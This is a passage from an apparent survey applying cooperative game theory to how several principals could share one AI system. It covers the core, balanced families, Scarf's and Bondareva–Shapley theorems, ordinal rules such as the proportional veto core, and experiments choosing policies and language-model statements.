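Some writers would not always want to prevent a group from leaving. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) compares people sharing an AI to a group choosing a restaurant, which may do better to split up than to force a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes. People whom an AI serves badly might likewise pool their resources and create their own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also favours many AI systems with different standards over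 one system for all of humanity. This is attractive when each group can build a good system, but it does little for the charity, whose own system would be worth only 4.

### People without a seat

Payoff vectors have entries only for principals, so no amount of harm to outsiders can by itself block an arrangement. The core can even exclude policies that are kinder to outsiders. Suppose a change to the AI would protect thousands of outsiders from serious harm but reduce each principal's own benefit from the AI by 1. Unless the principals care about the outsiders, all of them would be better off without the change, so the grand coalition would block it.

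In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes the "shareholders" who build, deploy, use or profit from an AI from the "stakeholders" it affects, and argues that misalignment matters most when these are different people. His example is predictive policing. Systems trained on arrest records send more police to neighbourhoods that are already heavily policed, which leads to more arrests there and more of the same records. The residents are most affected but have the least opportunity to correct the model.

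Making such people principals helps if they also receive an entitlement, or enough votes that others need their support. Under the fallback reading, becoming a principal does not by itself guarantee anything to someone who could secure nothing by leaving, because their entry in the payoff vector can be zero in a stable arrangement. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* suggests that others may have to represent small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to elicit.

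The principals could also ask an AI what the absent people would accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to list everyone involved in a situation, simulate a negotiation among them and consider what each would consent to. This could bring neglected interests to the principals' attention. But the absent people could not hold anyone to the result, and a simulated refusal would count only if the principals decided that it should.

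The law can also require an AI's owners to consider outsiders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its filing, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, its public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. Being affected does not in itself give those people a vote on the directors who do the balancing.

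## Balanced games and Scarf's theorem

No matter how the principals determine what each coalition can get, they may find that every arrangement has a coalition that can block it. It would help to know this before they start negotiating. If utility is transferable, there is an exact test for whether a stable arrangement exists. If it is not, Herbert Scarf's theorem in *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967) gives a condition that guarantees one. Both results depend on balanced families of coalitions.

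### Balanced families

Suppose three principals each have one unit of computing power to divide among joint projects. A coalition's project runs at half scale if every member gives it half a unit. Principal 1 could put half a unit into a project with principal 2 and half into one with principal 3, while 2 and 3 put their remaining halves into a project together. Each principal then uses their whole unit.

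A family of coalitions is *balanced* if some plan of this kind uses up everyone's resources exactly. Formally, each coalition S has a weight w(S) of at least 0, and the weights of the coalitions that include any given principal add up to 1. The three pairs form a balanced family, with a weight of 1/2 each. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} alone are not balanced, because using up the resources of principals 2 and 3 would take two units from principal 1. Bludov and Musin credit the resource interpretation, with time as the resource, to Danilov.

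When every weight is 1, the family divides the principals into separate groups, so Shapley (1972) calls balanced sets "generalized partitions" in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*. In one of his examples, with four players, the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} have weight 1/3 each, and {2, 3, 4} has weight 2/3.

The tests below need only the *minimal* balanced families, those that contain no smaller balanced family. With three principals, there are five besides the grand coalition: one made up of the three single principals, three that each split the principals into a pair and a single principal, and one made up of the three pairs.

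### The test with transferable utility

In the 1960s Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently proved that a game with transferable utility has a non-empty core if and only if

Σ w(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced family and its weights. The owners' voting game with payments fails this test. With weights of 1/2, the three pairs' totals of 20, 15 and 15 come to 25, and the grand coalition has only 20.

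One half of the proof is simple arithmetic. In a core division, the members of each coalition S together receive at least v(S). If we multiply each coalition's total payoff by its weight and add the results, each principal's payoff counts exactly once, because the weights of the coalitions containing that principal sum to 1. The payoffs therefore sum to at least Σ w(S) · v(S) and cannot exceed v(N), so Σ w(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N).

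The other half uses linear programming duality, a theorem that pairs certain minimisation problems with maximisation problems that have the same answer. The minimisation problem here is to find the smallest total payoff that would satisfy every coalition. By duality, this total equals the largest value of Σ w(S) · v(S) over all balanced families, so a stable division exists if that value is no more than v(N). In the owners' game the smallest sufficient total is 25, with 10 for the hospital, 10 for the clinics and 5 for the drug company. An outside funder would have to add 5 to make a stable division possible.

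### Scarf's condition

Without transferable utility, a coalition has no single total to multiply by its weight. Scarf's condition therefore asks about payoff vectors. Take any balanced family and any payoff vector x that every coalition in the family could provide to its own members. The grand coalition must also be able to provide x:

⋂ U(S) ⊆ V(N)

where the intersection runs over the coalitions in the family and U(S), as before, restricts only the payoffs of S's own members. The weights now serve only to determine which families are balanced. A game that meets the condition for every balanced family is a *balanced game*, and Scarf proved that every balanced game has a non-empty core.

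In the example of divided computing power, if every project that principal 1 could join gives it a payoff at a rate of x₁, then principal 1 gets x₁ however it divides its resources among them. The condition requires all the principals together to do at least as well as this combination of smaller projects.

In Example B, each principal can get 2 in one of its pairs but only 1 in the other, so a vector that both pairs can provide gives it at most 1. The vectors that all three pairs can provide are therefore exactly those up to (1, 1, 1).

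Without lotteries, the three principals cannot reach (1, 1, 1), because each of their four policies gives somebody 0. The game is not balanced, and its core is empty. With lotteries, choosing the three pairs' policies with equal probability gives (1, 1, 1). The other four minimal balanced families also satisfy the condition, since the three principals together can adopt any pair's policy, which leaves the third with the 0 it would get alone. The game is then balanced, so its core is nonempty.

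### Why the theorem holds

Scarf proved his theorem with an algorithm. Shapley's proof is more geometric and relies on a result about coverings of a *simplex*, now known as the KKMS theorem after Knaster, Kuratowski, Mazurkiewicz and Shapley. A simplex is a line segment for two principals, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

Each corner of the triangle represents one principal. Each pair is represented by the midpoint of the side joining its two corners, and the grand coalition by the triangle's centre. A family of coalitions is balanced exactly when the centre is a weighted average of the family's points. The three pairs together are therefore balanced, but {1, 2} and {1, 3} alone are not, because every weighted average of their midpoints is closer to corner 1 than the centre is.

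The proof turns the game into a labelling of the triangle. We measure payoffs so that each principal gets 0 alone, and choose a number M larger than any payoff a coalition can give one member without leaving another below 0. Each point of the triangle represents a starting payoff vector. Corner 1 represents (−3M, 0, 0), and the other corners follow the same pattern. All other points represent weighted averages of the corner vectors, so the centre represents (−M, −M, −M).

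From each starting vector, everyone's payoff rises at the same speed. A coalition drops out when it can no longer provide its members' payoffs, and the last coalition left is that vector's label. If several coalitions tie for last, the vector has several labels.

In Example B with lotteries, the payoffs rise equally from the centre. Each principal alone drops out at 0 and the pairs drop out at 1. The grand coalition drops out last, at 1.2, so it is the centre's label. It can reach 1.2 with a lottery that puts weight 0.1 on the policy worth 9, 0.6 on the policy of principals 2 and 3, and 0.3 on the policy of principals 3 and 1. If the policy worth 9 did not exist, the grand coalition and the three pairs would all drop out at 1, and the centre would have four labels.

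On each side, the labels contain only the principals at that side's two corners. On the side between corners 1 and 2, for example, principal 3 starts at 0, and at least one of the other two starts at −1.5M or lower. That principal can achieve its payoff alone until all payoffs have risen by at least 1.5M. By then principal 3's payoff is above M, which is more than any coalition could give it, so no coalition that includes principal 3 can be a label there. For the same reason, the only label at each corner is that corner's principal alone.

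The KKMS theorem states that any labelling with this property, in which each labelled region includes its own boundary, has a point whose labels form a balanced family. With two principals, one end of the segment has the label {1} and the other has {2}. If the label {1, 2} appears anywhere, it is balanced by itself. Otherwise, the regions for {1} and {2} together cover the segment, so they must share a point, and the labels at that point form a balanced family.

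With three principals, we can continuously move each point of the triangle to a weighted average of the positions of the labels near it. The edge rule keeps every point of a side on that side. Some point must therefore move to the centre, just as you can't make a hole in the middle of a rubber sheet without tearing it or pulling in its edges. The centre is then a weighted average of the positions of the labels near that point, so those labels are balanced. Repeating the argument with ever smaller neighbourhoods gives a point where a balanced family of labels meets.

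Let x be the payoff vector when the last coalitions drop out. Every coalition in the balanced family can provide x to its members, so by Scarf's condition the grand coalition can provide it too. No coalition can block x by making all its members strictly better off, because a coalition that could do so would not have dropped out yet. So x is in the core.

Bludov (2026), in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, connects this argument to the linear duality behind the Bondareva–Shapley test. He first proves duality with a covering argument, then allows nonlinear constraints. A coalition demands a fixed total in a game with transferable utility, but in Bludov's version the total depends on how the payoffs are distributed. In Example B, principals 1 and 2 demand a total of 2 if they have equal payoffs, because (1, 1) is the best equal outcome they can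 secure. If principal 1 gets 1 more than principal 2, they demand 3, because they can secure (2, 1).

Bludov's theorem gives a payoff vector that no coalition can block, along with balancing weights that are positive only for coalitions whose demands the vector exactly meets, a property called complementary slackness. Scarf's condition then implies that the grand coalition can achieve this vector. Bludov's theorem also implies that, with n principals, it is enough to check balanced families of at most n coalitions.

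### Stable games that fail the condition

The Bondareva–Shapley condition is necessary and sufficient, while Scarf's is only sufficient, as a small change to Example B shows. We again rule out lotteries and replace the policy worth 9 to principal 1 with one that gives 2 to principal 1, 3 to principal 2 and 0 to principal 3. The three pairs can still provide (1, 1, 1), but the grand coalition still cannot, since every policy gives somebody 0. The game is therefore not balanced.

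Yet (2, 3, 0) is in the core, because each pair includes a principal who would lose by leaving. Principal 2 would fall from 3 to 1 by leaving with principal 1, and from 3 to 2 by leaving with principal 3. Principal 1 would fall from 2 to 1 by leaving with principal 3. The core is therefore nonempty even though the grand coalition cannot provide (1, 1, 1).

This could not happen with transferable utility. If a balanced family's weighted total exceeds v(N), every division of v(N) gives at least one coalition in the family less than its worth. Without transfers, a shortfall at one payoff vector does not imply a shortfall at the others.

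### Sharper conditions

Louis Billera (1970) widened Scarf's condition by letting members of a coalition count unequally. In the changed example, suppose each pair's whole weight goes to the member who would lose by leaving (2, 3, 0), which is principal 2 in {1, 2} and {2, 3} and principal 1 in {3, 1}. Suppose also that the three principals count equally in the grand coalition.

A balanced family must now contain either principal 3 alone or the grand coalition, because no pair gives principal 3 any weight. Principal 3 alone can secure only 0. Similar reasoning limits principal 1 to 1 and principal 2 to 2. Every vector we need to check for Billera's condition is therefore at most (1, 2, 0), and the policy (2, 3, 0) gives each principal at least that much. The condition needs to hold for only one suitable choice of weights, so the core is non-empty.

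Even so, some games with a nonempty core are not balanced for any choice of weights. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) discusses an example from Billera. Principals 1 and 2 can leave and divide a total payoff of 2 between them however they like. All three together can reach (1, 1, 0) and nothing better, and every other coalition gets 0 for each member. The core contains only (1, 1, 0).

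If principals 1 and 2 count equally in their pair, the coalitions {1, 2} and {3} form a balanced family. Both can provide (2, 0, 0), but the grand coalition cannot. If principal 1 counts for more, adding the coalition {2} makes the family balanced again, and all three coalitions can still provide (2, 0, 0). If principal 2 counts for more, the same problem arises with (0, 2, 0).

Predtetchinski and Herings solve this by letting the weights depend on the payoff vector. At (2, 0, 0), the pair gives more weight to principal 2, who has less. A balanced family that includes the pair must then include another coalition with principal 1 in it. Apart from the grand coalition, the only candidates are {1} and {1, 3}, and neither can give principal 1 more than 0. The vector (2, 0, 0) therefore no longer prevents the game from being balanced. Predtetchinski and Herings prove that a game has a non-empty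 core if and only if some rule of this kind, without sudden jumps in the weights, makes it balanced.

This condition is exact but hard to use as a test. To show that every game with a non-empty core has suitable weights, Predtetchinski and Herings construct the weights from a vector in the core. Principals who do not yet know whether a stable arrangement exists have no such vector.

Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, independently found a closely related condition. They interpret the weights as *transfer rates*, the rates at which one member's loss becomes another's gain. Without transferable utility, these rates may change along the edge of the feasible set, so it makes sense for the weights to change too. The condition has to hold only at vectors on the outer edge of what the coalitions can achieve, where no coalition can make all its members better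 off.

Their approach can also pick out particular arrangements within the core, including one that avoids one-sided dependence. The charity needs the bank if, among the coalitions that can just provide a given payoff vector to their members, every one that includes the charity also includes the bank. The approach yields a core arrangement in which the bank needs the charity whenever the charity needs the bank, a result Reny and Wooders first proved for Scarf's balanced games. Principals who worry about one party holding the others hostage might prefer such an arrangement.

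Billera's result on games with convex feasible sets may be the most useful for a shared AI whose principals can use lotteries. For each coalition S other than the grand coalition, choose a vector of weights for its members, and let σ(S) be the largest weighted total of their utilities that S can achieve. The core is non-empty if and only if these weights can be chosen so that, whenever the coalitions' weight vectors, multiplied by amounts w(S) of at least 0, add up to a weight vector b for all the principals, the grand coalition can achieve a total weighted by b of at least Σ w(S) · σ(S).

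Example B with lotteries passes the test. If each pair's whole weight goes to the member who gets 1 by leaving, σ is 1 for every pair and 0 for each principal alone. For any b, the coalitions' side is then at most b₁ + b₂ + b₃, which the grand coalition can match with (1, 1, 1). With transferable utility, the members of a coalition must have equal weights for σ(S) to be finite, and the test becomes the Bondareva–Shapley condition.

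### The fractional core

The covering argument uses Scarf's condition only in its last step. Without the condition, the argument still gives a payoff vector that no coalition can block and that every coalition in some balanced family can provide to its members. Bludov and Musin call the set of such vectors the *fractional core*. The fractional core is non-empty in every game of the ordinary kind studied here, but Bludov and Musin show that it can be empty in a broader class of games where coalitions can issue threats.

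In the owners' voting game with payments, the fractional core contains (10, 10, 5), the same division that would have needed a subsidy of 5. The hospital and the clinics get a total of 20, and either of them plus the drug company gets 15, so no pair can do better. The three pairs, each with weight 1/2, support this division.

This cannot be carried out as a schedule in which each pair controls the AI half the time, because that would take one and a half times the available time. The pairs also cannot control the AI at the same time, since any two of them share a member and each pair needs the whole AI. The owners therefore cannot achieve (10, 10, 5) with one AI, and can only see how far they are from a stable arrangement.

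The fractional core is more realistic if coalitions run separate systems. Suppose the three pairs of owners could earn 20, 15 and 15 by pooling their own computers. Each owner could then split its computers evenly between two joint systems, with all three systems running at once. Together the systems earn 25 if half the computers bring half the benefit. If the benefit grows with the square of the resources, each half-sized system earns only a quarter as much as a full-sized one, and the total is 12.5.

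### When a shared AI gives a balanced game

Shapley shows that a trading economy gives a balanced game if each trader has a convex set of possible holdings, a convex set of possible productions and a *quasi-concave* utility. Convexity means that averages of possible plans are also possible, and quasi-concavity means that an average of two bundles is never worse than the less preferred of the two. The game is balanced because, given a plan for each coalition in a balanced family, every trader can take the weighted average of its bundles from the coalitions that include it, and these averages together use no more goods than the traders have. This model fits a shared AI if the principals mainly divide up private services, such as hours of computing for their own projects.

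A policy that affects everyone needs a different argument, because each principal's average would include plans that it did not help to choose. Martínez Mori and Toriello study this problem in linear production games where players pool resources to make public goods and each player's payoff is linear in the amounts produced. They prove that such a game is balanced if no player dislikes any of the goods.

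The proof multiplies the plan of each coalition in a balanced family by the coalition's weight and adds the results. The combined plan is feasible because it uses each player's resources exactly once. Each player gets at least its promised payoff from the plans of its own coalitions, since their weights add up to 1. The plans of the other coalitions can only add to this payoff, because nobody dislikes what they produce. The same argument applies to any subgroup, so if some players drop out, those who remain also have a stable arrangement.

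The main illustration is a bus agency with three riders who pay $1 each. A long line serves everyone, including the suburban rider, and a short line serves only the two downtown riders. If the agency neglects the short line, the downtown riders might take their $2 and run it themselves. Since an extra bus harms nobody, the theorem guarantees a service plan that keeps all three riders.

The theorem also applies directly to a shared AI under entitlements, if we treat the AI's time as the pooled resource and each policy as a public good. Each principal contributes its share of the time. A stable division of time must then exist, as long as no principal would rather have the AI sit idle than follow one of the policies.

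A similar argument works for fallbacks when a system's usefulness grows at least in proportion to its resources. The shared AI can spend a fraction of its time on each coalition's plan equal to the coalition's weight multiplied by its share of the resources. These fractions add up to all of the AI's time, and each plan runs on a system at least as useful per unit of resources as the one the coalition could have built. The example of the bank, the airline and the charity meets this condition because usefulness there is proportional to the square of resources.

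The guarantee fails if some principals dislike what others want. The core was empty in the earlier example where players 1 and 2 favoured a good that hurt player 3. A charity that objects to weapons research would be in player 3's position if it shared an AI with a defence contractor. A stable arrangement may still exist then, but the principals would have to look for it.

The guarantee also relies on lotteries or divided time. In an exchange economy, a large number of traders can help instead. Shapley and Shubik (1966), in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, show that an exchange economy with enough participants has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset, even if preferences are not convex. Some traders can hold one bundle while others hold another, which has much the same effect as averaging. Principals who share a single policy cannot each hold a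 different one, so adding more principals does not replace a lottery.

Voting power is less likely than resources to give a balanced game. A coalition can use only its own members' resources, so a balanced family of coalitions never uses more than the principals have. Under majority rule, each winning coalition controls the whole AI. Suppose any two of three principals can decide how the AI divides its time, and each cares only about its own projects. Any pair can give each of its members 50% of the AI's time, so every pair can achieve its part of the allocation (50, 50, 50). The three principals together cannot achieve this allocation because they have only 100% to divide. The game is therefore not balanced, and its core is empty even with lotteries.

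Shared interests can fix this. Suppose the AI can also do security research worth 60 to each principal, as in the earlier example. A pair can give one member more than 60 only by having the AI spend some time on that member's own projects, which leaves the other with less than 60. A vector that all three pairs can provide therefore gives at most one principal more than 60. If it gives no one more than 60, full-time security research provides it to all three. If it gives one principal more than 60, the policy that a pair including that principal would use to provide it also gives the third principal enough, because the other two principals benefit only from the time spent on security. The voting game is therefore balanced.

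## Stability without comparing people's utilities

Neither the core without transferable utility nor Scarf's condition requires adding one principal's payoff to another's. This is useful for a shared AI because there is no agreed way to compare a policy's value to a hospital with its value to a drug company. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another.

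### Changing the numbers

Suppose we replace each principal's utility uᵢ with fᵢ(uᵢ), where fᵢ is any continuous, strictly increasing function. A payoff vector x becomes f(x) = (f₁(x₁), …, fₙ(xₙ)), and every feasible set changes in the same way. Since fᵢ is increasing, yᵢ > xᵢ exactly when fᵢ(yᵢ) > fᵢ(xᵢ), so coalition S can use y to block x in the old game exactly when it can use f(y) to block f(x) in the new one. This means x is in the old core exactly when f(x) is in the new core, and both vectors describe the same policy. The core therefore depends only on how each principal ranks the options, a property economists call *ordinal invariance*.

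The TU core does not have this property. In the owners' voting game with payments, drug design was worth 15 to the company and the core was empty. If we halve the company's numbers, its preferences stay the same, but the three pairs' totals become 20, 10 and 10, and (10, 10, 0) is back in the core. The core is empty whenever drug design counts for more than 10. This is a problem if the principals have no common currency, but not if the numbers are sums of money, since we can't halve the company's dollars and leave everyone else's unchanged. Pekeč, in *Meaningful and Meaningless Solutions for Cooperative N-person Games*, calls a statement about a game "meaningless" if its truth depends on which acceptable scale we choose. Without payments, (10, 10, 0) is stable whatever number we give to drug design.

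A sum of utilities fails in the same way. Diagnosis totals 20 and drug design 15, but doubling the company's numbers gives drug design the higher total. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies how to combine several people's objectives into one AI policy and points out that this difficulty arises in practice. An AI can learn what people want by watching what they do, but doubling all of a person's rewards would not change that person's best course of action, so the AI cannot learn the scale of the rewards from behaviour.

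The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Some changes to a party's payoffs alter this solution even though they preserve the party's ranking of outcomes. In an example from Kıbrıs's *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008), the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The product is largest at t = 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoff doubles the product at every tariff, so the solution stays at 1/2. But if the candidate's payoff is √t, which ranks the tariffs in the same order, the solution falls to 1/3. The core contains every tariff from 0 to 1 in all three versions.

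### What lotteries add

If the parties can use lotteries, replacing t with √t does change the candidate's preferences. With a payoff of t, the candidate values a coin toss between tariffs of 0 and 1 as much as a guaranteed tariff of 1/2. With √t, it values the toss only as much as a guaranteed tariff of 1/4, so it is more cautious about gambles. If a lottery's value is its expected payoff, only a linear rescaling leaves preferences over lotteries unchanged.

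The core is still ordinal when lotteries are possible, but the rankings must then include the lotteries. Applying an increasing function to the value of each lottery leaves the core unchanged, but applying one to the values of the policies before we take the average can change it. In Example B, the lottery with payoffs (1.1, 1.4, 1.1) was stable. Suppose principal 1 ranks the four policies as before but is more cautious, so that its favourite counts as 3 in the average instead of 9. The same lottery now gives principal 1 only 0.5. Principals 1 and 3 would block it, because they could leave together and get 1 and 2 respectively. To check whether a lottery is stable, we therefore need to know each principal's attitude to gambles, which is harder to find out than a ranking of policies, but we still do not need to compare one principal with another.

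Lotteries make the feasible sets convex, but only on the right utility scale. Suppose two principals divide an AI's time and their payoffs add up to at most 1. If we square both payoffs, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are still feasible, but their midpoint (1/2, 1/2) is not, because an even division of the time now gives (1/4, 1/4). The set is no longer convex, although the principals, their options and the core are unchanged. Scarf's condition gives the same answer on either scale, but Billera's test adds up weighted utilities and assumes convex sets, so we have to apply it on a scale where they are convex.

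### Picking one point from rankings

Since the core can include every possible tariff, a rule that picked one fair and efficient point using only ordinal information would be valuable. In 1969, Lloyd Shapley published a proof that no such rule exists for two parties if it can use only the set of feasible payoffs and the disagreement point.

Kıbrıs gives a short version of the proof. Suppose the efficient payoffs satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 1 and both parties get 0 if they disagree. Replace x₁ with √x₁ and x₂ with 1 − √(1 − x₂). On the efficient line 1 − x₂ equals x₁, so the new payoffs are √x₁ and 1 − √x₁, which also add up to 1. The set of feasible payoffs is unchanged, so the rule must pick the same vector. But an ordinal rule's choice must also change along with the utilities, so an even split of (0.5, 0.5) would have to become about (0.71, 0.29). Only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet both requirements,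 because they are the only feasible vectors that the change leaves alone. The rule must therefore give one party everything or leave both with nothing.

In an earlier version of *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) concludes that bargaining has to involve intensity of preference, because bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, Myerson (1977) shows how utility comparisons return when we relax the ordinal requirement. Four other conditions together force a two-person rule to equalise the parties' gains on some pair of scales, and choosing those scales amounts to comparing the parties' utilities.

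With three parties, a fair ordinal rule does exist. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, calls it the Shapley–Shubik rule. It starts at the disagreement point and finds a payoff vector p such that the result is efficient if any one party gets its starting payoff and the other two get their payoffs in p. The procedure then repeats from p. If three principals divide an AI's time and get nothing without a deal, the first step gives each of them 1/2, since two halves use up all the time. The next steps give 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, and the sequence converges to 1/3. Each step depends only on which vectors are efficient, so the choice of utility scale does not matter.

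With two parties, the same procedure alternates forever between (0, 0) and (1, 1). *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* (Safra and Samet) extends the three-party rule to larger groups, where a step can have several solutions that must be combined. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) shows that three self-interested parties who make offers in pairs approach the three-party rule's outcome as they have more time to agree.

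The rule's choice doesn't depend on what pairs can get by leaving, so it may not be in the core. Given the fallbacks of the bank, the airline and the charity, the rule gives them about 45.7, 29.7 and 24.7, which no coalition blocks. If the bank and the airline could get 80 together by leaving, they would block this division, since it gives them only 75.3 in total.

### A proportional share of the vetoes

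Shapley's result applies to rules that use only payoffs. A rule can also count alternatives, and Kıbrıs notes that many ordinal rules exist when the number of alternatives is finite. One of the best known is the *proportional veto core*, which Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. It lets any share of the people veto roughly the same share of the alternatives. Formally, a group T out of n people blocks an alternative *a* if all its members prefer every alternative in some set B to *a*, and B contains more than a share 1 − |T|/n of all the alternatives. For example, 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 41% of policies to it.

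This is a core in the sense used so far. A group can secure for its members whatever payoffs they are sure to get once it has ruled out its share of the policies. The group's power is proportional to its size, as with an entitlement to the AI's time, but it is a power to rule out policies.

Suppose the hospital, the clinics and the drug company must choose one of four policies (all diagnosis, mostly diagnosis, mostly drugs or all drugs). The hospital and the clinics rank them in that order, and the company ranks them in reverse. A majority would choose all diagnosis. But the company is a third of the group, so it can block a policy if it prefers more than two thirds of the options to it. It prefers three of the four policies to all diagnosis, so it can block all diagnosis. The hospital and the clinics together can block both policies that favour drugs, which leaves "mostly diagnosis" as the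 only policy that can't be blocked.

There is always some alternative that no group can block. This is easy to show when there are n people and n + 1 alternatives. Let each person in turn strike out the alternative they like least among those left, and call the remaining one a. Suppose every member of a group T prefers every alternative in a set B to a. Each member struck out an alternative they like less than a, so B contains none of those |T| alternatives, nor a itself. B therefore has at most n − |T| of the n + 1 alternatives, which is no more than a share 1 − |T|/n, so T cannot block a.

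In the tariff negotiation, each side can veto just under half of the range, which leaves a tariff of 1/2 whether the candidate's payoff is t or √t. The veto core avoids Shapley's result by using the range of tariffs as well as the payoffs. But it needs a way to measure that range, and a different scale would move the midpoint.

### Vetoes over AI policies

An AI has infinitely many possible policies, so Alamdari and colleagues measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting them. They describe each policy by how often the AI takes each action in each situation. If there is one situation and three tasks, these frequencies are the shares of time spent on each task, and the possible policies form a triangle. With more situations and actions, they form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. A principal's payoff is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so for any payoff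 level, a flat cut separates the policies that give the principal less from the rest.

A coalition S blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some region that has at least a share 1 − |S|/n + ε of the volume, where ε is a small margin. To find an unblocked policy, the algorithm has each principal in turn remove its worst policies with a flat cut, placed by binary search so that it removes about 1/n of the original volume. After all n cuts, a small region remains, and the algorithm returns the policy there with the highest total payoff. This last step does compare principals' utilities, but only to choose among policies that survived every cut.

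The result also depends on how the designers describe the AI's actions. Suppose two principals each care about one task, A or B. Each vetoes half of the possible divisions, and the AI splits its time equally. If the designers list B as two tasks that B's supporter values equally, the possible policies form a triangle, and most of its area gives A less than half the time. The same vetoes then leave A with 29% of the time.

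Alamdari and colleagues adapt other ordinal rules to volumes. Under *quantile fairness*, they judge a policy by the share of all policies that each principal likes less. For example, each principal prefers an equal three-way split of time to 5/9 of the possible divisions. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of principals, there is always a policy that each principal prefers to at least about 37% of the alternatives. The *max-quantile* rule chooses a policy that makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible.

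They tested several rules in a simulation where an AI can inspect one of five warehouses at a time. Neglected warehouses become risky and then have incidents. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses, and a random factor scales the penalties that person attaches to incidents. The table gives the *Gini index* of people's results after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. The index is 0 when everyone does equally well.

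| Rule | 5 people, one warehouse each | 10 people, random warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | 0.439 | 0.202 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Most people with a policy in their top 20% | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| Most people with a policy in their top 10% | 0.079 | 0.126 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.063 |

Maximising the total almost ignored one person. The ordinal rules gave more equal results, but the experiment did not include the veto core. It also gave people random penalty scales, which directly affect the two rules that compare raw payoffs. The experiment left out a rule that rescales each person's payoffs to the same range before adding them up, which would have been harder to beat.

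### Vetoes over generated text

The same idea can help a group choose a statement written by a language model. The Habermas machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground and picks among them with the Schulze voting rule. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that this rule lets a slight majority override a minority. They propose the veto core instead, and measure the size of a set of statements by the probability that a chosen language model produces one of them, rather than by volume. If the model insults a minority in 1% of its drafts, even a small minority can block the insults.

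The algorithm draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random to strike out their least favourite remaining statement until one is left. The sample size it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is again the margin for blocking. It does not depend on the number of people, so the method is practical for large populations.

To test it, they had a language model play 100 fictional people on each of six political topics, writing a statement for each person and ranking all 100 statements. The voting rules used only 20 people and 20 statements. The score was the smallest margin ε at which no coalition among all 100 people would block the chosen statement, so lower is better. On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008, Schulze 0.0108 and a random choice 0.0609. Plurality voting, which picks the statement with the most first places, scored 0.0865. The veto rule was likely to win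 because the score measures what that rule is designed to achieve, but it notably needed only a fifth of the people and statements.

The language model also wrote compromises, which scored about 0.003 on abortion when it had the people's rankings or descriptions. When all the fictional people were conservative, its compromises scored 0.1065 with their descriptions and 0.2775 with only the topic, compared with 0.0013 for the veto rule. A model's default compromise is thus a poor substitute for asking a group with unusual views.

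Other recent work extends the veto core beyond choosing a single winner. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) applies it to complete rankings, where a group's objection limits how high an option can be placed. This could suit an AI with an ordered list of priorities. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends it to choosing several winners at once.

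### Mild wishes and vital needs

Ignoring how strongly people prefer an outcome has an obvious drawback. Under majority voting without payments, the hospital and the clinics would block (9.9, 9.9, 1000) in favour of (10, 10, 0). With payments, the company could easily buy their agreement, but a charity with the same need and no money could not.

The veto core can do the same. Suppose a hospital and a charity must choose among three policies and, for the sake of argument, that we can compare their payoffs:

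| Policy | Hospital | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 9.9 | 1 |
| Z | 9.8 | 100 |

The hospital vetoes Z and the charity vetoes X, which leaves Y. Moving from Y to Z would lower the hospital's utility by 0.1 and raise the charity's by 99.

*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) examines how large such losses can be in a model where people and options are points in space and people prefer closer options. With m options, the proportional veto core can include one whose total distance from everyone is 2m − 1 times the lowest possible, or 39 times with 20 options. A variant that weights each option by its share of first-place votes has a worst case of 3 times, the best that any rule without randomness can guarantee from rankings alone. But the variant protects minorities less, because an option that nobody ranks first has no weight when a group tries to block a choice.

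One reply is that we do not know the numbers in the table. If the parties report how strong their own preferences are, they have a reason to distort them. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, a risk-averse candidate does better under the Nash solution by pretending not to be, which moves the tariff from 1/3 to 1/2. People can misreport rankings too, and Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that every reasonable rule of the kind they study can be manipulated in this way.

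*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* defends a possible middle course, which is to rescale each party's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and then add them up. This would not help the charity much. The hospital's tiny range would count as much as the charity's huge one, so X and Z would tie with a total of 1 each.

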